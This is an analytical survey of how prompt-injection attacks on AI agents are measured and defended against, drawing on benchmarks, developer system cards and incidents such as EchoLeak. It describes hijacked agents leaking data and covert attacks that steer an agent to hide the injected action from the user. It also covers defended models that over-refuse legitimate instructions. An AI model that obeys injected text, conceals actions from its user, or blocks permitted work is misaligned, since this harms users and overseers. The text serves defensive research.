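An attack can succeed partway, so its measured success rate depends on which step the tester counts. When Chen, Chen and colleagues ran InjecAgent's fixed prompts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent fetched the private data in 18.8% of theft cases but sent it out in only 4.7%. Counting the fetch as success would make the reported rate four times as high. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), WASP, a benchmark for web agents, scores partial progress and completion separately. Chen, Chen and colleagues also sort failed attacks into those the agent partly carried out, detected or ignored.

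Results also depend on how the runs are judged. *INFUSE* (2026) scored the same runs with a language model and with simple rules. The average rates differed modestly, at 19.6% with the model and 15.4% with the rules, but the difference was larger for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.2% with the model as judge and 11.4% with the rules, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 8% and 9%, so the choice of judge changes which of the two looks safer.

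Most tests also ignore whether the user would find out. If the mail assistant forwards the invoice and then mentions it in the summary, the user can at least call the accounts department. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, split the attack success rate into two parts:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

A successful attack is covert if the agent's final answer reveals nothing about the injected action. GPT-4o judged this from the answer, and the researchers compared its judgements with another model's and with human labels.

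In 2,087 successful attacks on *AgentDojo*, whether the agent reported the injected action depended largely on what it did next. In 71% of overt cases, the agent stopped after the injected action and reported it. In 68% of covert cases, it went back to the user's task and its answer covered only that. Lee and colleagues then added text to existing attacks that steered the agent back to the user's task, which raised covert success by up to 23.7 percentage points. This makes it likely that returning to the user's task causes the agent to leave the injected action out of its answer.

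Covert attacks also complicate the measurement of utility under attack, because an agent that completes the user's task after being hijacked looks more useful and is harder to catch. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment in nearly all their scenarios, so an attack that the assistant openly reported usually counted as a failure. *AgentDojo*'s standard attack success rate would have counted the same attack as a success.

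### Tools, refusals and missed text

*InjecAgent* gives the model little beyond the tool the user needs and the tool the attacker wants. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) added two more tools because a model might pick the attacker's tool without being told to. Removing the tools an attack needs lowers its success rate. *AgentDojo* includes a defence that selects the tools for a task before the agent reads outside data. With this defence, all three sets of attacks that Chen, Chen and colleagues tried on DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded only 0.4% of the time. The defence does protect the agent, but this result doesn't measure whether the model can resist an injection when the attacker's tool is available.

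A weak agent may look safe because it never notices the attack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) gives this explanation for a 120-billion-parameter open model that fell for fewer attacks than OpenAI's GPT-5 models. An agent may also look safe because it is cautious and stops working. In *Conartist* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 41.7% of the users' tasks, and none under the most explicit attacks.

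A model that refuses an injected request might also have refused it from the user, so Edelman and colleagues divided the success rate of injected requests by the success rate of the same requests from the user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* points out that *AgentDojo* can run each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, so it can supply the second rate.

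Together, these choices can move a single model almost anywhere. The published rates for GPT-5.4 include:

| Test | Attack success |
|---|---|
| *Conartist*, one multi-step attack on a computer-using agent | 3.5% |
| Automated attacks in a May 2026 paper, cited by Ye and colleagues | 25% |
| Edelman and colleagues, forged user turns in *AgentDojo* | 47.8% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tasks that include legal filings | 58–59% |

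The same May 2026 paper reports an attack success rate of 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5% in the Gray Swan contest. The contest figure averages over all attempts by all participants, whatever their skill, so it doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues, who expect skilled people to do better than automated attacks.

### Can two reported rates be compared?

A reader can check the following before treating one defence as stronger than another:

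1. **Agent.** Do both tests use the same model version, reasoning setting, harness and tools? If not, compare each defence with its own undefended agent.
2. **Cases.** Do they use the same version of the benchmark and weight its environments equally?
3. **Attacker.** Did the attacker know about the defence and see the results of failed attempts? A fixed-text rate and an adaptive rate aren't comparable.
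4. **Attempts.** Is the rate per attempt, or the share of cases broken within *N* attempts? If *N* differs, the simple formula won't convert one into the other.
5. **Success.** Did the attacker need the whole goal or only one tool call, and did the attack have to stay hidden? Did code or a language model decide?
6. **Obedience.** How often does the agent carry out the same request when the user makes it?
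7. **Usefulness.** How many ordinary tasks does each defended agent complete?
8. **Sample.** Do the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance?

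## What do developers report about agents in use?

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on agents they had set up themselves. For commercial products, the main evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Their figures can be hard to compare because the tests differ. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that no attack on its browser agent succeeded with all safeguards on. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, it reports that 90.93% of attack attempts on Opus 5 as a coding agent succeeded with one of those safeguards off. The two tests also used different attackers and different surfaces (the kinds of environment an agent works in), and in the second, an older model could answer in place of Opus 5.

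### Defences in Anthropic's products

Anthropic uses two main layers of defence around the model, a combination it calls auto mode. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier checks the tool calls the model proposes and blocks dangerous ones. In the mail example, the probes might miss the stranger's forged request, but the classifier could still stop the assistant from forwarding the invoice.

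Many Anthropic products run the probes, and Claude Cowork, an agent that can operate a browser, always runs them. Auto mode is available in every product that uses Anthropic's Chrome connectors and is the default in Claude Code. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the probes or auto mode.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) lists two additions for coding agents: a classifier that screens actions before they run and an open-source sandbox that security teams can audit. It also describes "preserved thinking", which stops API customers from editing the model's earlier context. Anthropic introduced this feature to make its models harder to copy, but it should also make forged reasoning harder to insert into a rebuilt conversation history. The feature applies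 only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Pasted text may need separate attention. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages as an area where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. Anthropic says its probes inspect tool results, so they may never check an email that the user has pasted into the chat. That email would also carry the user's role label.

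### Defences in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. OpenAI argues that a filter in front of the agent usually misses such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It therefore tries to limit what a deceived agent can do.

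One defence is to look for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is any route by which an attacker can influence the agent, such as an email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a web address that contains private data. OpenAI's check for this, Safe Url, looks for cases where the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it finds one, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

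The check applies to page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from many sources. Applications in ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent. These measures address only data theft.

OpenAI also keeps attacking its own agents, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes. OpenAI trains language models by reinforcement learning to find injections that unfold over long tasks. When these models find a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains the agent's model against it and uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. The Decoder reported that one such discovery led to a security update for Atlas. Even so, OpenAI said in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers would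 probably persist (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use in its products for misaligned behaviour. The monitoring is meant to catch a model that misbehaves of its own accord, but it might detect one that an outsider has hijacked too.

In OpenAI's automated test of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for what was apparently GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in Astra's robustness training, so the improvement may be smaller against unfamiliar attacks. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the fixed prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, but it doesn't mention doing this for the injection test. OpenAI has also retired two older injection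 tests, one for connected services and one for search and function calls, because recent models scored at or near the maximum on them.

### Browser agents since November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic published results from attack tests on its browser extension. An adaptive automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The original safeguards lowered this to 7.6%, and improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, the corresponding rates were 12.0%, 11.1% and 2.4%.

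By July 2026, Anthropic had a different test, which used attacks from professional red-teamers against an agent running in Cowork, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Against Opus 5, 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode. For Opus 4.8, the success rate was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode, or one attempt in 1,290.

The attacker, the environments and the number of attempts all changed between the two tests, so the fall from 1.4% to zero can't be read as a measured improvement. The later test seems to be harder, since Opus 4.8 without safeguards did much worse on it than the older Opus 4.5 had done in November. The results within the July test are better evidence of progress, because Opus 5 was far more resistant than Opus 4.8 under the same conditions.

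The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode on, but the headline is stronger than the result supports. Attackers broke 11 of the scenarios without auto mode. Even with auto mode, the result is statistically compatible with an attacker breaking about 2% of similar scenarios. The attacks may also have been out of date. Anthropic explains in the September card that its browser attacks were first generated against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody revised them to get past auto mode.

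### Attack success by surface

The table gives results for Claude models with written reasoning switched on, where available. Percentages are shares of attempts, and the numbers in brackets are scenarios with at least one success. The added safeguards were probes for coding and computer use (operating a computer through its screen), and auto mode for the browser in July.

| Surface and date | Model | Without added safeguards | With them | Attempts | Attacker |
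|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% | 100 per environment | Anthropic's adaptive program |
| Browser, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 10 per scenario | Red-teamers, in a test by Anthropic |
| Browser, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 10 per scenario | The same |
| Coding, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 200 per scenario | Gray Swan's Shade |
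| Coding, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 200 per scenario | Gray Swan's Shade |
| Coding, September 2026 | Opus 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 200 per scenario | A stronger version of Shade |
| Computer use, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 200 per scenario | Gray Swan's Shade |
| Computer use, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 200 per scenario | Gray Swan's Shade |

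Shade is an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer models.

Results can be compared within a row or between rows with the same surface and date. In those comparisons, Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces. Probes stopped about 70% of the coding attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, but under 30% of such attacks in computer use. Anthropic doesn't explain this difference.

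Comparisons between surfaces are less reliable because the scenarios and the number of attempts differ. The browser column also includes the effect of the classifier for tool calls, so it isn't evidence that probes work better in browsers. OpenAI's 0.21% isn't comparable with any of these figures because it comes from a different attacker and is an average over queries.

The stronger Shade succeeded at least once in every coding scenario, even with the probes on. Anthropic describes this attacker as a stress test that exceeds what it expects in reality, because real attackers don't know the target deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. That's partly fair, since a stranger doesn't know which files the victim has open or what the victim has asked for, but attackers can practise on their own copy of Claude Code. The test also didn't include the classifier for tool calls, so the 18.21%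 isn't an estimate for Claude Code in its default mode.

### A safeguard that weakened another

Anthropic's newest models have classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When a classifier detects one, the product can pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model that is also easier to hijack. Anthropic's injection tests did not include this fallback until September.

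With the fallback model included, the original Shade's attack success rate against Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Opus 4.8, the fallback, had answered 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 never fell back, and the rate against it was still 0.3%, although Anthropic may have carried that figure over from July.

The effect on Fable 5.1 was larger. The original Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and the fallback model again answered every request in which an attack succeeded.

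The 56.87% figure is more relevant to customers because the product includes the fallback. Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that hadn't triggered a classifier, and those may have contained weaker attacks, so it is too early to conclude that the model alone is nearly immune. On Gray Swan's shared benchmark, where far fewer requests went to the fallback, the two routes were about equally safe (0.06% and 0.07%).

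Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 also sends most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, so the same weakness could affect Opus 5.5. The September card also corrects Gray Swan's labelling of some earlier runs of Claude 5 models as "without thinking". The models were reasoning in those runs because the API's default had changed.

### The same attacks on different developers' models

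Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark allows some comparison between developers. It replays attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The July version had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 5, with a 0.2% chance of success in one attempt and a 2.0% chance of at least one success in 15. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15.

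By September, the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts had risen to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, 1.0%. The best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan had added attacks and the new runs included the fallback, so the rise for Opus 5 doesn't mean the model deteriorated.

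To reduce bias in the benchmark, the September card leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, which tend to do worse because people wrote attacks specifically for them. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without injection probes but tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Any such protection would favour Anthropic's competitors, so it can't explain Claude's lead. However, these figures come from Anthropic's own cards, and the attacks were not revised for each model.

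A low score here also doesn't show that a model can tell who wrote a message. When tool results were not escaped, Opus 5 carried out Edelman and colleagues' forged user requests about as often as real ones. A model could reject most of the competition attacks as suspicious and still attribute a harmless-looking request to the wrong author.

### Why one model scores differently across deployments

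Attack success rates vary with the environment the agent works in. For Fable 5.1, the chance that at least one of 15 benchmark attempts would succeed was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero with connected tools. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported a wider gap for Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt in a graphical one succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate there reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the test may have used the same set as the July test, in which attackers succeeded in only one scenario against Opus 5.

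Reasoning has no consistent effect on safety. Opus 4.8 was safer in coding with reasoning on than with it off (7.03% against 17.44%), but less safe in the browser (31.5% against 17.8%). A company therefore can't assume that a setting that helps on one surface will help on another.

An agent's permissions determine how much damage a successful attack does. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same injection might have little effect on an agent in a tight sandbox but could expose private data if the agent can reach stored passwords and the whole file system. Some developers restrict what the agent can do, which limits the damage but doesn't make the model more resistant to injection. Some offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials, and others stop the agent from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

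The length of a task matters because a longer task usually involves more outside text. Suppose an agent reads *n* outside texts per task, a share *q* of them contain an injection, and each injection succeeds with probability *p*. When these rates are low, the expected number of hijackings per task is about

*n* × *q* × *p*

If a browsing agent reads 50 pages per task (*n*) and one page in 10,000 contains an injection (*q*), a *p* of 3.7% means about one task in 5,400 is hijacked. The values of *n* and *q* are invented, because real ones depend on the deployment. An assistant that reads five emails would be hijacked a tenth as often at the same rates, though attackers may target inboxes more than web pages. Anthropic's browser test measures only *p*, because it includes only environments where the agent is certain to see the attack.

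### Attacks outside the laboratory

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the clearest case of several layers of defence failing together. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Their attack got past a classifier that detects injections, the removal of outside links and a restriction on which sites the page could contact. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2025 and said that no customers had been affected.

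EchoLeak is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's claim that an attack on auto mode must defeat two layers "independently". The layers act at different points, but an attacker can design one email to get past both. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both if the misses were unrelated, but 10% would if both layers missed the same attacks.

OpenAI has confirmed a similar attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack used an email that appeared to be about a staff restructuring and claimed that the recipient's assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside compliance system. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source. The email presented the theft as routine office work, and the user's broad request gave the agent a reason to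 follow the email's instructions, so the attacker didn't need to forge a message boundary.

Neither case shows how often criminals use such attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. OpenAI says that the attacks it sees against ChatGPT mostly try to extract secrets from a conversation, and that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. Its account would not include attacks that succeeded unnoticed.

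### What developers do not publish

OpenAI's guidance doesn't give the number of attacks behind that statement or the share that failed. It also doesn't report how often Safe Url intervenes or how often users approve the transmission when asked. Approval rates would help show whether people read these warnings or click through them.

Anthropic's July results have a similar gap. The injection tests in the Opus 5 card measure how many attacks got past the probes and auto mode, but not how many harmless tool results the probes flagged or how many legitimate actions auto mode's classifier blocked. Auto mode is the default in Claude Code, which suggests that false alarms are tolerable there, but customers can't weigh them against the protection without those figures.

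Earlier Anthropic cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model directly. The July card had no such results because the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up. A live bounty would test whether people can get past the current product's safeguards by revising their attacks, which can't be tested with the replayed browser attacks.

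## How much usefulness do defences cost?

The injection tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 don't show how much legitimate work the safeguards interrupt. Users who lose too much work to a defence may switch it off. The loss takes several forms, and benign utility, the usual measure, captures only some of them:

| Form of loss | In the mail example | Does benign utility show it? |
|---|---|---|
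| Blocked task | Software refuses to send an invoice because the address came from an email | Yes |
| Deleted data | A filter removes a supplier's genuine change of bank details | Only if the task needed that text |
| Refused or unfinished request | The assistant finds a login code the user needs but won't enter it | Only if the benchmark has such tasks |
| Extra approvals | The user has to confirm ten calendar entries one by one | No |
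| Delay, computing and upkeep | A second model rereads every email | No |
| Task the design can't express | "Do everything on the list Priya sent" | Only if the benchmark has such tasks |

Upkeep matters most for sandboxes. Someone has to configure each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out.

### Ordinary days and days under attack

A defence can help an agent complete more tasks under attack but fewer when there is no attack. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a filter that removes instructions from tool results. On *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o, the filter raised utility under attack from 40% to 67% but lowered utility without attacks from 82% to 71%.

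Whether the agent completes more tasks overall depends on how often it meets an attack. If a defence loses *D* points on ordinary tasks and gains *G* points on attacked ones, the two balance when the share of tasks containing an attack is

*a* = *D* / (*D* + *G*)

For the filter, that is 11/38, or 29%. The table also includes results from *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), which tested several defences on the open-weight model Gemma-4-12B. SecAlign++ is the training recipe behind Meta-SecAlign, PromptGuard 2 is a classifier from Meta, and RAISED is the paper's own training method.

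| Defence and benchmark | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Break-even share of attacked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISanitizer, *AgentDojo* | 82% → 71% | 40% → 67% | 29% |
| SecAlign++, *AgentDojo* | 84.5% → 77.3% | 64.0% → 74.8% | 40% |
| RAISED, *AgentDojo* | 84.5% → 83.5% | 64.0% → 80.5% | 6% |
| PromptGuard 2, *AgentDojo* | 84.5% → 84.5% | 64.0% → 42.9% | Never gains |
| SecAlign++, AgentDyn | 61.7% → 45.6% | 55.5% → 46.2% | Never gains |

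Few agents are likely to meet an attack in 6% of their tasks, let alone 40%, so these defences rarely produce a net gain in completed work. They have to be justified by the harm they prevent. Benign utility can also understate how much work an agent loses to a defence. PromptGuard 2 doesn't seem to reduce benign utility, but an attacker who triggers the defence can stop a third of the work the agent would otherwise have finished.

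### NetInjectBench and approved changes

Network engineers normally need approval to change a configuration, so their work is a good test of whether a defence can reject a forged approval and still honour a real one. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, wrote 130 scenarios in which an agent receives a task and a ticket, alert, log or chat message, then picks one tool. The text contains an attack in 80 scenarios, such as a fake approval. Another 40 are routine, and in the last 10 the agent should apply a change that has genuine approval. Three small open-weight models each ran the scenarios:

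| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Useful actions under attack | Useful actions, routine work | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.50% | 16.67% | 96.67% | 30 of 30 |
| Written warning | 25.63% | 72.69% | 99.15% | 30 of 30 |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 18.33% | 77.50% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two-pass judge | 10.00% | 84.58% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Configuration tool disabled | 5.00% | 94.17% | 96.67% | 0 of 30 |
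| Metadata gate | 0% | 99.17% | 98.33% | 30 of 30 |

The two-pass judge is a second call to the same model, which is given the task and the proposed tool call but not the ticket or the approval record. It blocked 15% of the attack cases, and unsafe actions went ahead in another 10%. If every call it blocked was unsafe, it caught 36 of 60 unsafe calls. Without the approval record, it can't tell an approved change from an unapproved one and might well have blocked both. Shayoni and colleagues ran the judge and spotlighting only on attacks, so we don't know how much either defence would interfere with legitimate work.

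Disabling the configuration tool scored very well on the attack measures, but it also blocked every approved change. It still let through 12 unsafe lookups of the network's layout, because they used a different tool.

The metadata gate compares each proposed change with a record in the change-management system. The approval status, maintenance window, tool, device and patch must all match, and there must be a request number. If any check fails, the gate runs a harmless diagnostic tool instead. No attack got past the gate, but this follows largely from the design, since none of the attacks had a matching record. The gate also let all 30 approved changes through, which is more informative, although these came from only ten distinct scenarios. In a separate check of its logic, the gate accepted ten valid records and rejected 90 altered ones.

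The gate works only if records exist and attackers can't change them. A colleague's emailed request for an invoice rarely comes with a record.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most defences have no approval record to consult and have to judge the text itself. Suppose 1 in 10,000 tool results is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million results:

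- 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

That is about 111 false alarms for each true one. In general, if a share *q* of results is malicious, the detector catches a share *c* of those and its false positive rate is *f*, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

*f*(1 − *q*) / (*cq*)

With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, a task that reads 50 harmless results has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm. To interrupt only 1% of such tasks, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.02%. Real errors tend to cluster, however. If a supplier's standard email footer triggers the detector, it will do so every time. Clustering therefore affects fewer tasks, but the same ones fail repeatedly.

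Injections on the open web may be rarer than 1 in 10,000 pages. Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, the same detector would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms for each true one. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording, and the rate on random web pages is a poor guide to the rate in an inbox that someone has chosen to attack. Many of the confirmed injections were fairly harmless, and the most common one was a request for random numbers.

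The phrase search matched 20,350 pages, with only 1.1 false matches for every true one. The false matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Fixed phrases rarely appear by accident, so a filter built on them disrupts few users, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the attack.

How much a false alarm reduces an agent's usefulness depends on what happens after a call is flagged. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode's classifier for tool calls on 10,000 real calls by its own staff. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and adding a second stage that reasons about each flagged call cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted because it was overeager, not because of an injection.

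At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a run of 50 independent calls has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. But when the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's injection probes disrupt the agent's work even less, because they add a warning to suspicious text and let the agent read it.

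### Approval fatigue

If the harness instead asks the user about every alarm, the protection depends on the user's attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers that replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

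Anthropic used this study to justify a product change. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so working developers might be more careful, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, the rejection rates are so low that I wouldn't rely on routine approvals as a main defence. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and users reject 13.6% of what it flags, the combination stops about 12% of attacks.

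Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they review more carefully when the decisions are fewer and larger.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, treat approvals as a cost to measure. They report the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals:

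TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks)

Published tests of systems like CaMeL and FIDES usually compare a defended agent that is allowed no user approvals (*k* = 0) with an undefended agent that effectively has unlimited approvals. This overstates how much usefulness the defences take away from a product that would ask the user about risky actions anyway.

The agent Prudentia extends FIDES with knowledge of the security rules, so that it can plan around them. On *AgentDojo*, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing designs. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole piece of text, so an email with a ten-item to-do list needs one decision instead of ten. However, a careless endorsement would also authorise an eleventh item that an attacker had added.

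### When the agent should follow what it reads

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as a to-do list, a setup guide, a support ticket or a colleague's request that the user has asked it to handle. The filter in *PISanitizer* disrupted 13 tasks, 11 of which depended on an instruction it had removed.

Trained models can make the same mistake. In one example from Dhouib and colleagues, the user asks an agent to change a password without further help. The original model uses its tools to retrieve a verification code and completes the change. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which consistently penalises following directions in tool results but gives little reward for following legitimate ones.

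RAISED tries to correct the imbalance in three steps:

1. The original model invents tasks that require it to act on guidance in a tool result, then solves them.
2. The same model writes injections and places them in some of the tool results.
3. A copy of the model trains on both the clean and the injected versions. In each case, the target is the original model's probabilities for the next token on the clean version.

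Because the legitimate guidance stays in place, the copy has to keep acting on it and ignore only what the attacker added. AgentDyn is a good test of this because its tasks include legitimate instructions from third parties. The original model completed 61.7% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, and 53.4% of attacks on it succeeded. SecAlign++ cut attack success to 1.0%, but task completion fell to 45.6%. RAISED cut attack success to 1.6% and completed 60.0% of tasks.

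This is good evidence that some of the lost usefulness comes from the training method and isn't inevitable. The security result is less certain because *AgentDyn* (2026) uses attacks that its developers consider relatively weak against the latest models, and Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. The model that wrote the training injections also couldn't see the user's request, so many injections were probably irrelevant to the task. RAISED may have taught the copy to ignore only irrelevant instructions, which wouldn't help against an attacker who guesses what the user wants.

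### The contextual-integrity argument

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can prevent every such attack without also blocking some honest requests. The argument builds on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms specify who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and on what terms it may pass.

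Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Paying is appropriate if the approval is real, but the email would read the same if it were fake. An attacker can also invent a reason, such as an important client who will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting today. An agent that can't check such claims has to treat true and false ones alike.

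Their formal version is short. Let *w*⁺ be a situation in which the action is appropriate and *w*⁻ an attack in which it isn't, and suppose the agent observes exactly the same thing in both. If it acts with probability *p* on that observation, then

P(act in *w*⁻) + P(block in *w*⁺) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. The proof is sound, so the argument depends on how often its conditions hold.

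The first condition is that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it need not exist in every deployment, and that a trusted check can remove it. In one of their experiments, an attacking model wrote and revised emails to make an assistant send a reply that its user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Its most common method was to quote a made-up earlier message from the user, which a harness could have caught by searching the user's sent mail.

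The agent must also have no option besides acting and blocking. In this experiment, the system prompt told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user. Asking the user can distinguish two situations that otherwise look identical, although approval fatigue makes it an unreliable check.

Some of the other failures in the paper have little to do with ambiguity. When the user had authorised only reading tasks, Llama-3.3-70B still replied to 49.8% of emails that claimed no special authority, and Meta-SecAlign replied to 85.1%. In another test, an email thread contained one request the agent could carry out and one that needed the user's approval. GPT-5.2 carried out the second without approval in 65% of scenarios. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and GPT-5.4's fell from 34% to zero. Current agents are well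 short of the theorem's limit, so clearer instructions and better judgement could still prevent attacks without blocking more honest requests.

The argument is strongest for claims about the outside world that no record covers, like the impatient client. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect these to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which seems right. Even here, "always fall" is too strong, because an agent that declines every such request never falls for the attack. It loses the honest requests instead. Suppose a share *r* of these messages are attacks, a successful attack costs *L*, and an honest request is worth *V*. Acting is worthwhile only if

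*rL* < (1 − *r*)*V*

With *L* at $5,000 and *V* at $20, fewer than about 1 in 250 of the messages can be attacks.

### Weighing attack losses against lost work

An operator can make a similar comparison for a whole defence. Let *a* be the share of tasks that contain an attack, *s*₀ and *s*₁ the attack success rates without and with the defence, and *u*₀ and *u*₁ the benign utilities. If a failed task costs *W*, the net benefit per task is roughly

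*a*(*s*₀ − *s*₁)*L* − (*u*₀ − *u*₁)*W*

This ignores the effect on the user's work during attacks, which is small when attacks are rare. For illustration, assume that 1 task in 1,000 contains an attack and that a person has to redo each failed task at a cost of $5. The success rates and utilities below are Dhouib and colleagues' results for Gemma:

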